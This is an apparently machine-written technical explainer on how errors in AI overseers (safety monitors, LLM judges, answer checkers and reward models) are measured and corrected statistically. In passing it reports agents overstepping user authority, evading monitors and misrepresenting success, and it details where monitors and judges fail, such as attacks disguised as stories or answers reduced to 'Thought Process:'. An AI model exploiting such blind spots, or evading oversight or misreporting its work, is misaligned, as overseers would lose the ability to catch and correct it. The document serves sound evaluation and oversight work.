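# How much oversight degrades when the AI overseer makes errors

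## The overseer as a measuring instrument

An AI overseer is a system that reports on the behaviour or output of another AI system. Developers use overseers to stop dangerous actions before they run, grade benchmark answers and supply the rewards used to train new models. Human reviewers can do the same work, but they are slower and cost more. Overseers make mistakes, and anyone who relies on one needs to know how its mistakes affect the result.

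An AI overseer's errors can be studied with an old statistical method for measurements that can be wrong. The true state is the fact the overseer should detect, such as whether an action was harmful or an answer correct. The reading is what the overseer reports about that fact, as a yes/no verdict or a score. Because usually nobody checks the true state, the method uses the cases where someone did check to describe how readings err, then works out how those errors affect conclusions based only on readings. Epidemiologists have long used it for diagnostic tests and for rough estimates of what people ate or breathed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI by treating the human label as the truth and the verdict of a large language model (LLM) as a noisy measurement of it.

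### Four kinds of overseer

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, the monitor, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a typical miss. A user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. The monitor correctly classifies the force-push as destructive but wrongly treats the user's request as consent. The monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

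*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as an LLM judge, a model that marks open-ended work. The judge marked short science answers against ten-point checklists. Where an answer lacked a point, Zhu often inserted a decoy, a sentence on the same sub-topic with different content. The judge credited 10.4% of the absent points and rejected 0.1% of the present ones.

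Verifiers compare an answer with a reference or run a program against tests, and many are ordinary scripts rather than models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that a script that matches text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, accepting one and rejecting the other. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) lists real cases, including a script that marked "f(x) = 2x" wrong because the model had put a box around it.

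Reward models score how good a response is, mostly so that another model can train on the scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers. Their accuracy at ranking right answers above wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%.

None of these counts as an error until someone has defined the true state. Accepting a right answer reached by faulty steps is correct if the verifier's job is to check final answers, but it is a mistake if the job is to reward sound reasoning, as Gupta and Joshi note. The meaning of "false positive" also depends on the overseer's job, because a positive is a case that has the property the overseer looks for. For a monitor that property is harm, so a false positive is a harmless action blocked. For a judge or verifier it is usually correctness,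 so a false positive is a wrong answer accepted.

### Scores and verdicts

The simplest model of an overseer that gives scores is

score = true quantity + error

where the error averages zero and has no relation to the true quantity. The variances of the two parts then add up, and the reliability ratio is the share of the score's variance that comes from real differences between cases:

reliability ratio = variance of true quantity / variance of score

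A reliability figure means little without the spread of the cases behind it. If the true quality of a batch of essays has a standard deviation of 2 marks and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio of true variance to total variance is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the same judge marks a more even batch, with a standard deviation of 1 mark, the ratio drops to 0.5, although the judge is no worse than before. Zhu demonstrated the effect with KR-20, a related coefficient from educational testing that measures how consistent the items of a checklist are with one another. In simulations with a constant judge error rate of 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. On the real answers, KR-20 was 0.52 both for the judge's verdicts and for error-free gold labels (verdicts that evaluators trust as the true state, usually from careful human review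 or an exact check).

Describing the accuracy of an overseer's verdicts takes two numbers. The true positive rate (TPR), called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real positives that the overseer reports as positive. The false positive rate (FPR), or one minus specificity, is the share of real negatives that the overseer reports as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM judges this way and gives the extreme case of a judge that marks every answer correct. Its TPR and FPR are both 1, so its verdicts carry no information about which answers are correct.

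Youden's index, J, puts the two together:

J = TPR − FPR

A perfect overseer has a J of 1, and the judge that approves everything has a J of 0. An overseer with a J below 0 would do better if its verdicts were reversed.

The example overseer throughout has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10, so its J is 0.80. Given 1,000 cases, half of them positive, it flags 450 of the 500 positives, misses 50, and raises 50 false alarms. Unless the text says otherwise, its errors are random in the sense defined below. Real overseers can have a higher or lower J. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) tested seven open-weight models on judging whether answers matched a reference. On the easier half of the material, J ranged from 0.09 for the smallest model to 0.91 for the best.

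| Overseer | Positive means | TPR | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example overseer | set by each use | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Auto mode monitor (Anthropic) | agent oversteps | 0.83 | 0.004 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge (Zhu) | point is present | 0.999 | 0.104 | 0.90 |
| Rule-based maths checker (Gupta and Joshi) | answer is correct | 0.896 | 0 | 0.90 |
| LLM as maths verifier (Gupta and Joshi) | answer is correct | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.50 |
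| One-billion-parameter judge (Zhang and Martinez) | answer is correct | 0.878 | 0.786 | 0.09 |

J does not show which way an overseer errs. Zhu's judge and the rule-based checker have nearly the same J, but the judge errs almost entirely by accepting too much and the checker errs only by rejecting too much. A designer can also trade one error for the other, as in the auto mode monitor. Its first stage, a quick filter, has an FPR of 8.5% and misses 6.6% of real oversteps. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the filter flags, which cuts the FPR to 0.4% but raises the misses to 17%. J only falls from 0.85 to 0.83, but the user is needlessly interrupted at about one in 250 acceptable actions instead of one in twelve.

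Both rates also depend on the kind of case. In a later test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the monitor blocked 89% of the clearly dangerous commands that researchers had slipped into coding sessions. Human reviewers have a TPR too, and it can be low. The 1,053 paid testers who saw the same commands rejected 13.6% of them.

TPR and FPR start from the truth and ask what the overseer reports. A person looking at an alarm has to reason the other way. Precision is the share of reported positives that are real, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly positive:

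precision = TPR × base rate / (TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

In the batch of 1,000 above, 450 of the 500 reported positives are real, so precision is 0.90. Precision would be lower if the batch had fewer real positives, even with the same overseer.

### Random and systematic error

An error is random if its probability depends only on the true state of the case. The example overseer misses one real positive in ten. If those misses are random, the case's length, topic and wording don't affect the chance of a miss. A systematic error also depends on other features of the case, so the overseer repeatedly misreads the same kind of case. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) experiments with several such errors. One checker rejects correct answers in a particular format, another accepts any output that contains a chosen keyword, and a deliberately extreme one rejects everything written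 in English.

TPR and FPR do not show whether a checker's errors are random or systematic. If a tenth of correct answers are in decimals, a checker that misses all of those has the same TPR as one that misses a random tenth of correct answers. More data alone does not settle this either. Random error shrinks as a study grows, but systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large one, according to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*.

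Running the overseer again on the same case reveals only the part of the error that varies from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's majority verdict, and a majority vote over many runs removes most of that instability. One of the models also tended to prefer the first answer, which won the majority in 21 of the 29 tasks. Repeating the question with the answers in the same order would not remove that bias.

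An overseer can give consistent scores that are wrong. Of two small judges in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the one that repeated its own scores more consistently agreed less with human raters. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on several altered versions of each finance question. About 60% of the wrong answers came with high consistency across the versions, and in most of those the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, but a judge built on such a model has no obvious protection from the same fault. Zhang and Martinez measured the fault directly in judges and found that, on their easier material, ten readings of one case carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent readings.

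### Differential error

An error is differential if, given the true state, it is related to the outcome under study, and nondifferential otherwise. The classification therefore depends on what someone wants to learn from the readings. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* gives the example of recall bias. If illness changes how people remember their past diet, the error in the diet data is related to the disease being studied.

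An error can be systematic without being differential. Suppose a researcher compares two models using the checker that rejects every decimal. If each model writes 10% of its correct answers in decimals, the checker's TPR is 0.90 for both, so the error is not differential. If one model instead writes 30% in decimals, the checker's TPR for that model drops to 0.70 and the error becomes differential, even though the checker isn't told which model wrote each answer.

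*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of three LLM judges that decided whether web-browsing agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the real successes in the shortest third of the runs, but only between 18% and 48% in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, as Ameur and colleagues acknowledge, but agents whose successes take longer will look worse than they are. The paper lets these rates vary by case, with a separate J for each kind of run, because a single average can be wrong for every agent in the comparison.

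### Classical and Berkson error

The score model above describes classical error: the reading scatters around the truth, as with an imprecise scale. In Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the truth scatters around the reading:

true quantity = score + error

Here the error is unrelated to the score. *Methods to account for uncertainties in exposure assessment* traces this kind of error to studies that assign every member of a group the group's average exposure, though their real exposures vary around that average. An evaluator introduces the same kind of error by giving each of a model's answers that model's average mark.

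Classical error makes scores vary more than the truth, while Berkson error makes them vary less. Under Berkson error, the variance of the truth divided by the variance of the score is therefore above 1, so the ratio cannot be interpreted as a proportion.

Overseers that learned to predict gold labels often lean towards the Berkson side, since a model in doubt does best by guessing near the average. In *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning*, predictions of education levels from Twitter data came out too high where the truth was low and too low where it was high. A user can also produce this kind of error on purpose. *Quantifying the short-term effects of air pollution on health* gives the formula for the best linear guess at the truth from a classical score:

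best guess = (1 − reliability ratio) × average + reliability ratio × score

If the average score is 6 and the reliability ratio is 0.8, a score of 9 is adjusted to 8.4. The remaining error is Berkson error.

Yes/no verdicts do not fit the classical model of measurement error, which assumes that the error is independent of the true value. An overseer giving such verdicts can err only by missing a real positive or raising a false alarm on a real negative, so the error always depends on the truth. Describing its errors therefore requires two rates, one for misses and one for false alarms.

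### What people do with a reading

How much an overseer's errors matter depends on how its output is used. An evaluator who reports a rate, such as the share of an agent's actions that were harmful, needs only the total to be right, and misses and false alarms cancel out in a total. They don't cancel out for an engineer who must decide whether to shut the agent down because of a single alarm. The engineer relies on the overseer's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, which depends on how common harmful actions are.

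A researcher studying a relationship, such as whether longer tasks bring more misbehaviour, first has to ask whether the overseer's errors are differential, which here means that the error rates change with task length. Random errors usually also make the relationship look weaker than it is. Choosing the best of many outputs depends only on the highest scores, so an error that would cancel out in an average can change which output is chosen.

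Training is the only one of these uses in which the overseer's readings change what they measure, because the model adjusts to whatever the overseer rewards. The model cannot learn to trigger a random error, as Gupta and Joshi observe, but it can learn to trigger a systematic one. The overseer's error rates on earlier outputs may then poorly predict its error rates on later ones.

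## Measuring the overseer's error rates

An overseer's TPR and FPR come from a calibration sample, a set of cases that have both a gold label and a reading from the overseer. The calculation is simple and treats the gold labels as the true state. Most of the difficulty is in the earlier steps of deciding what counts as an error, choosing the cases and getting the gold labels right.

### From definition to estimate

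The evaluator has to decide which cases are positive and which of the overseer's outputs count as flags. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a filter that looks for malicious instructions in the traffic between AI agents and their tools. The filter can refer a message to a human reviewer instead of deciding, and it refers 68.5% of all traffic. If a referral counts as a detection, the TPR is 94.77% and the FPR is 11.70%. If only an outright denial counts, the TPR for the same run is 0.80% and the FPR is 1.51%, so J drops from 0.83 to slightly below 0.

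Measuring error rates also requires a rule for counting crashes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four programs that check maths answers. One returned no verdict on 12.7% of the correct answers and accepted the rest, so its TPR is 87.3% if crashes count as rejections and 100% if they are left out. Counting crashes as rejections can also make a program look more accurate than it is, because a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would have an FPR of 0 without having judged any of them.

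Some published error rates have a different denominator from TPR and FPR. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 answers that rule-based checkers had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. This figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, so it depends on the base rate, as precision does. If 90% of all answers are correct, half of the example overseer's rejections are wrong, although it rejects only 10% of correct answers. Overall accuracy also misleads, because a judge that accepts nearly everything looks accurate when most answers are correct, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out.

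Both the positive and the negative calibration cases should resemble those the overseer will face in use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) gives an example in which the negatives did not. Its detector looks for agents that leak data because an attacker has tampered with their stored memory. The first FPR came from sessions in which an attacker had tampered with the memory but no data leaked. A follow-up used ordinary sessions in which an agent sent a status email. The detector raised a false alarm in 24.7% of the 2,080 sessions where consulting the memory was optional, and in 57.6% of the 2,080 where it was compulsory. It was flagging any session in which the agent read its memory before sending something.

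Gold labels usually come from people, who should not see the overseer's verdict before giving their own. Xin avoided human labelling by constructing cases with a known answer. If "1/2" is correct, so is "1/2" followed by a full stop, and any checker that rejects it has made an error. Adding one to a correct whole number gives a wrong answer, so a checker that accepts it has also made an error.

With the labels in place, the evaluator calculates each rate and an interval around it. Xin uses the Wilson interval:

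(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases behind it and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the example overseer flags 90 of 100 gold positives, the interval for its TPR runs from 0.83 to 0.94. Unlike the simpler textbook formula, this one still gives an interval with some width when a sample contains no errors. For example, Xin's checkers made no errors on 573 rewrites of one kind, but the interval for their miss rate still reaches 0.7%. Only more gold labels can narrow these intervals, so running the overseer on more unlabelled cases does not help.

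The last step is to break the error rates down by kind of case. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Some are probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and others are language models with a detection prompt. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

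| Error | Attention probe | Redesigned probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, short attacks | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks inside very long inputs | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, attacks disguised as stories | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
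| False alarms, harmless security questions | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

Tested only on short requests, the attention probe would have seemed about as good as the other two. Kramár and colleagues also chose each probe's alarm threshold on one set of requests and measured the probe's errors on another, because a threshold looks more accurate than it is on the requests used to choose it.

### Rare positives

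Serious misbehaviour is rare, so a random sample contains few cases of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and severe misrepresentation of success in about another 2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a lower figure for the company's own coding tasks. In 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI's monitor gave Astra 34 flags at the second-highest severity level and none at the highest.

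At a base rate of 2%, 200 randomly chosen cases contain about four positives. The example overseer would flag all four about two times in three, and the evaluator would then estimate its TPR at 100%. The FPR estimate would be much more precise because it would use the other 196 cases.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show the same imbalance. The miss rate of 17% is based on only 52 real oversteps, because each one required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice. Its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The FPR of 0.4% is based on 10,000 actions, so its interval is only 0.3% to 0.5%. In one of OpenAI's tests, the monitor's apparently lower TPR on an older model was due to only two misses.

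An evaluator who has a stock of labelled cases can choose how many of each class to use. This needs no reweighting, because TPR depends only on the positives and FPR only on the negatives. Lee and colleagues begin with about ten of each, make rough estimates of the error rates and then set the split:

negatives / positives = (1 / reported rate − 1) × √(FPR / (1 − TPR))

The reported rate is the share of all cases that the overseer flags. When both error rates are low, this split of labels between negatives and positives gives roughly the narrowest interval around a corrected rate. For the example overseer and a reported rate of 20%, that means labelling four negatives for every positive. Someone estimating how common a rare behaviour is should therefore use most of the labels to measure the false positive rate (FPR). Relying on the overseer to catch that behaviour requires a precise estimate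 of the true positive rate (TPR), which means finding more positives.

An obvious way to find them is to label more of the cases that the overseer flagged, but the results then need reweighting. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are dangerous. The example overseer flags 900 of the dangerous actions and 9,900 of the harmless ones. Reviewers label one in ten of the flagged actions and one in a hundred of the rest. On average they find 90 dangerous actions among the flagged ones and a single one among the others. Those raw counts would put the TPR at 0.99 and the FPR at 0.53. Counting each flagged action ten times and each unflagged action a hundred times gives the right values:

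TPR = 900 / (900 + 100) = 0.90

FPR = 9,900 / (9,900 + 89,100) = 0.10

The TPR estimate is still imprecise because it depends on how many missed actions the reviewers happen to find. More than a third of such samples would contain no missed actions, which would give a TPR of 1, and a sample with two would give 0.82.

Reviewers find more misses among the unflagged cases if they can use another signal to decide where to look. Auto mode's cautious first stage provides one. That stage has a miss rate of 6.6%, compared with 17% for the full system, which implies that about 60% of the full system's misses are actions that the first stage flagged and the second stage cleared. Only about 8% of harmless actions are flagged and then cleared in this way. Reviewers could label a large share of the actions cleared by the second stage and a small share of the rest, then weight the results to correct for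 the uneven sampling.

Evaluators can also write their own positive cases, but these may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, a third of its miss rate on real oversteps.

### Errors in the gold labels

Gold labels contain errors too, which can make the measured rates too high or too low. The table shows the error rates an evaluator would measure for the example overseer if 5% of the gold labels were wrong.

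| Gold labels | Base rate | Apparent TPR | Apparent FPR | Apparent J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | any | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 5% wrong, at random | 50% | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| 5% wrong, at random | 2% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 5% wrong, only where the overseer is wrong too | 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Random labeling errors make the overseer look worse than it is, and much worse when positives are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are real positives and reviewers mislabel 5% of cases. They would label 490 negatives as positive and 10 positives as negative, so 490 of the 680 cases labeled positive would be harmless. The overseer would correctly leave most of those 490 unflagged, and each would be counted as a miss. Reviewing all 680 a second time would remove most of this error with little extra work.

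When the reviewers and the overseer make the same errors, the overseer appears more accurate than it is, because those errors are counted as correct judgments. This is a particular risk when another language model supplies the gold labels. Rechecking only the cases where the label and the overseer disagree won't reveal shared errors, and tends to inflate the overseer's measured accuracy.

Label errors of this size occur in practice. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined 2,821 programs that had passed one set of tests but failed a stricter set, which would normally make them all false positives. However, some of the stricter tests were faulty and rejected good code. As the labelling rules were revised, the share of programs confirmed as wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57%. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 16.4% of a model's maths answers that had been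 marked wrong were right.

The overseer may also lack information that the labeller had. OpenAI reviewed a test of whether agents ask for consent before acting, and attributed most of the monitor's misses to mismatches between the monitor and the grader. In some cases the user's approval came in a later message that the monitor couldn't see.

### Published error rates

Xin's audit is the most detailed measurement of answer checkers. It started from 4,990 correct maths answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in 43 ways to get 307,420 verdicts. It counted a miss when a checker rejected a mathematically identical answer in a form that the checker nominally supports. By that definition, and with crashes counted as rejections, the four checkers accepted 95.2%, 87.3%, 79.9% and 53.8% of the correct answers. The last two are the same software library with different settings. With the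 default settings, which accepted 79.9%, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the misses.

A user would see different rates from these, because Xin did not weight the rewrites by how often models produce them. For example, the audit's one big false positive problem was in a checker that accepts any number within 0.01% of the right answer, so it accepts an answer that is off by one only when the right answer is 10,000 or more. Its overall FPR on off-by-one answers was 16.0% because 16.0% of the numbers in Xin's sample were that large.

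Other studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey tested checkers on real model answers. Rule-based checkers recognised 86% to 93% of correct maths answers on average, but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. Programming tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs. For one popular benchmark, the original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that an extended set rejected, though inspection confirmed only about half of these as false positives.

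LLM judges also tend to accept too much. A weak judge in the survey marked medical answers against a list of criteria. Measured against the verdicts of a panel of frontier models, it marked 10.3% of unmet criteria as met and missed 6.8% of those that were met. On science answers, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. These rates don't count any errors that the judge shares with the panel. One reward model was too strict instead, rejecting 39.2% of correct maths answers and accepting 2.0% of wrong ones, though the wrong answers were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to spot.

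Deliberate attacks produce far higher error rates. When the answer was only a symbol or an opening phrase such as "Thought Process:", the older model Llama-3-70B accepted it as correct 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time.

AI developers have published less about the monitors they run. They have published the most about auto mode, whose miss rate varies greatly from sample to sample. In the table, a miss is an action that the system should have stopped but let through.

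| Positives | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 52 real oversteps at Anthropic | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in coding sessions | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic had strengthened the monitor | 7% |
| 142 actions beyond the user's authority, in an outside stress test | 81% |

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the stress test, which put the agent in 128 staged scenarios that varied in how much an action would affect and how risky the setting was. Claude Opus labelled the 253 resulting actions, and humans verified the labels. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the acceptable actions, and its J was about −0.01, compared with 0.83 on Anthropic's own data.

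Part of the gap arises because the 81% miss rate covers every action, including any the monitor never checked. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside its project without asking the monitor. Among the 160 actions in the category that the monitor does check, the miss rate was still 70.3%. The scenarios were probably harder than everyday work. Anthropic's sample, on the other hand, may be too easy, since it contains only oversteps that an employee refused or someone flagged later, and so leaves out those nobody noticed. The miss rate in normal use could be well above 17%, but we can't estimate how far above from staged scenarios.

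For some monitors, only the alarm rate has been published. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), an earlier version of Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) refused 0.38% of production traffic. If nearly all traffic is harmless, the FPR can't be much above 0.38%, even if every refusal was a mistake. TPR can't be estimated from this figure. OpenAI's monitor has an alarm level for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, but only false positives and synthetic tests have triggered it, so nobody can yet measure that level's TPR on real cases.

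### Why a measured rate may not last

If only the base rate changes, the judge's measured true and false positive rates still apply. For example, a new model may give fewer correct answers while the judge remains as accurate as before on both correct and incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that these rates stay the same, which fails when the cases within each class change.

A stronger model's wrong answers can be harder to recognise. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without an answer key, whose false positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepted) rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models it checked got stronger. OpenAI found that monitors reading only the model's written reasoning usually did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, mainly because Astra writes down less of its reasoning. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better on Astra. In one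 of those tests, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in places where they were easier to notice.

Harder tasks have a similar effect. The verifier without an answer key rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. The same verifier would reject 24.8% of correct answers if they came equally from those two groups, and 44.2% if nine in ten came from the hardest quarter.

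Developers also change the overseer, which changes its error rates. Anthropic's auto mode monitor did worse on the real oversteps when it was shown the agent's own messages and the results of its commands. When Anthropic hid the user's messages instead, the monitor missed the fewest oversteps but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic strengthened the monitor after Apollo Research attacked it. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, partly because it includes attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic beforehand.

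Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend publishing the overseer's version and settings along with its error rates. When the overseer supplies training rewards, they recommend measuring those rates on outputs from the model being trained, at the start and end of training.

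## Correcting a reported rate

To estimate how often an agent misbehaves, an evaluator can run an overseer on every action and report the share it flags. That share is usually wrong, no matter how many actions it covers, because the overseer misses some harmful actions and flags some harmless ones. An evaluator who knows the overseer's TPR and FPR can calculate the true rate from the reported one. In practice, the TPR and FPR are themselves estimates, and the correction magnifies any error in them.

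### From the reported rate to the true rate

Here a positive is a harmful action. The flagged actions are the harmful ones that the overseer catches plus the harmless ones that it mistakes for harmful:

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Since J is TPR minus FPR, this simplifies to

reported rate = J × true rate + FPR

If 5% of an agent's actions are harmful, the example overseer flags 0.80 × 5% + 10% = 14% of them, and most of those flags are false alarms. If a fix then halves the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate falls only to 12%, so the fix looks much less effective than it was.

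False alarms push the reported rate up and misses push it down. They cancel when the true rate is

FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR)

The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below the point where the two errors cancel, and too low when it is above. For the example overseer, that point is 50%. Lee and colleagues use the example of a more lenient judge, which accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. It overstates the accuracy of any model whose true accuracy is below 75%.

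Reported rates of rare behaviour tend to be too high, even when the overseer raises few false alarms. With the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode's monitor, false alarms and missed oversteps cancel out when 2.3% of actions are oversteps. If one action in a thousand were an overstep, the monitor would flag 0.48% of actions, nearly five times the true rate. If 5% were oversteps, it would flag only 4.5%.

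Solving the equation for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / J

For the example overseer, the corrected rate is (14% − 10%) / 0.80 = 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for medical screening in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator. It corrects only the overall rate and doesn't show which flagged actions were harmful. Developers can also use it to adjust training rewards. The formula can't be used when J is 0, because such an overseer flags the same share of actions whatever the true rate is.

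Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to an East African survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Using a TPR of 0.941 and an FPR of 0.031 from an earlier study of the test, they get a corrected rate of 2.4%. But that FPR came from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. The corrected rate would have been 5.7% if none of the 32 had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

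Impossible results like that appear whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated FPR or higher than the estimated TPR. They can arise by chance when the calibration sample is small or, as Edwards and colleagues point out, because the error rates were estimated on cases unlike the ones under study.

The method also works for judges that give grades. Lee and colleagues replace TPR and FPR with a table of how often each true grade receives each reported grade, and invert the table. They simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when reviewing 1,000 papers. It gave about 40 papers the lowest grade when 50 deserved it, and the correction raised the estimate to 54. A longer scale needs more gold labels because each grade has its own error rates to estimate.

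### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate depends on three estimates, and each adds to its variance:

variance = [reported rate × (1 − reported rate) / readings + (1 − true rate)² × FPR × (1 − FPR) / negatives + true rate² × TPR × (1 − TPR) / positives] / J²

"Negatives" and "positives" are the numbers of gold labels of each kind. Running the overseer on more actions shrinks only the first term. Suppose an evaluator has 200 gold labels of each kind and so many readings that the first term vanishes. At a true rate of 5%, the example overseer gives

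variance = (0.95² × 0.09 / 200 + 0.05² × 0.09 / 200) / 0.80² = 0.00064

The standard error is the square root of this variance, or 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 10%. Even with unlimited readings and 400 gold labels, the evaluator can't tell an agent that almost never misbehaves from one that misbehaves in 10% of its actions.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the FPR. With 200 labelled negatives, an evaluator could easily measure it as 8% or 12% instead of 10%, which would make the corrected rate 7.3% or 2.6%. The corrected rate would be negative in about 3% of such calibration samples.

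Correcting a weak overseer's reported rate takes many more labels for the same precision, because the correction divides the variance by J². An overseer with a TPR of 0.60 and an FPR of 0.40 has a J of 0.20, and the same 400 labels would give an interval of ±32 points. Getting back to ±4.9 points would take about 8,500 labels of each kind.

Lee and colleagues build their confidence intervals from this formula after adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. They tested the method in simulations with 1,000 readings, 200 gold labels and the lenient judge described above. The 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except near the point where misses and false alarms cancel. The method also worked on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. With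 human labels for a tenth of the votes and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals covered the true win rates of six models at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Dividing the 400 labels better between positives and negatives narrows the interval somewhat. For the example overseer and a reported rate of 14%, Lee and colleagues' allocation rule assigns 344 labels to negatives, which reduces the interval from ±4.9 points to ±3.8.

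But the evaluator could instead have people review 400 randomly chosen actions. That gives 5% ± 2.1 points, a much narrower interval than either. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate beats a plain human review with the same number of labels, assuming unlimited readings and a large random calibration sample. If the overseer misses positives as often as it flags negatives, J must be above 0.71 and the true rate must not be too close to 0 or 100%. For the example overseer, the true rate must be between 17% and 83%, and most serious misbehaviour falls outside that range.

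None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does without the TPR and FPR, and estimates how far off the reported rate is as a whole. For the example overseer it might go like this:

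1. Run the overseer on all the actions. It flags 14%.
2. Have people review 400 of those actions, chosen at random. Suppose they find 20 harmful ones, or 5%.
3. Look up the overseer's verdicts on the same 400. Suppose it flagged 60, or 15%, so its rate was 10 points too high.
4. Subtract the 10 points from the 14%, which gives an estimate of 4%.

The estimate is a little low because the overseer happened to raise a few more false alarms than usual in the sample. Plain PPI overreacts to such accidents. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and lets the readings adjust it only as much as they deserve:

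estimate = harmful share of sample + λ × (share flagged overall − share flagged in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives plain PPI, and 0 ignores the overseer. With unlimited readings, the best λ is the share of flagged actions that are harmful minus the share of unflagged actions that are. For the example overseer at a true rate of 5%, this difference is 0.32, because only about a third of its flags are right. The estimate becomes 5% + 0.32 × (14% − 15%) = 4.7%.

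The table compares the methods for the example overseer, with 400 gold labels on randomly chosen actions and unlimited readings. The figures are the half-widths of the 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Method | True rate 5% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human review alone | ±2.1 | ±4.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±3.7 | ±3.7 |
| PPI | ±3.0 | ±3.1 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | ±1.8 | ±2.9 |

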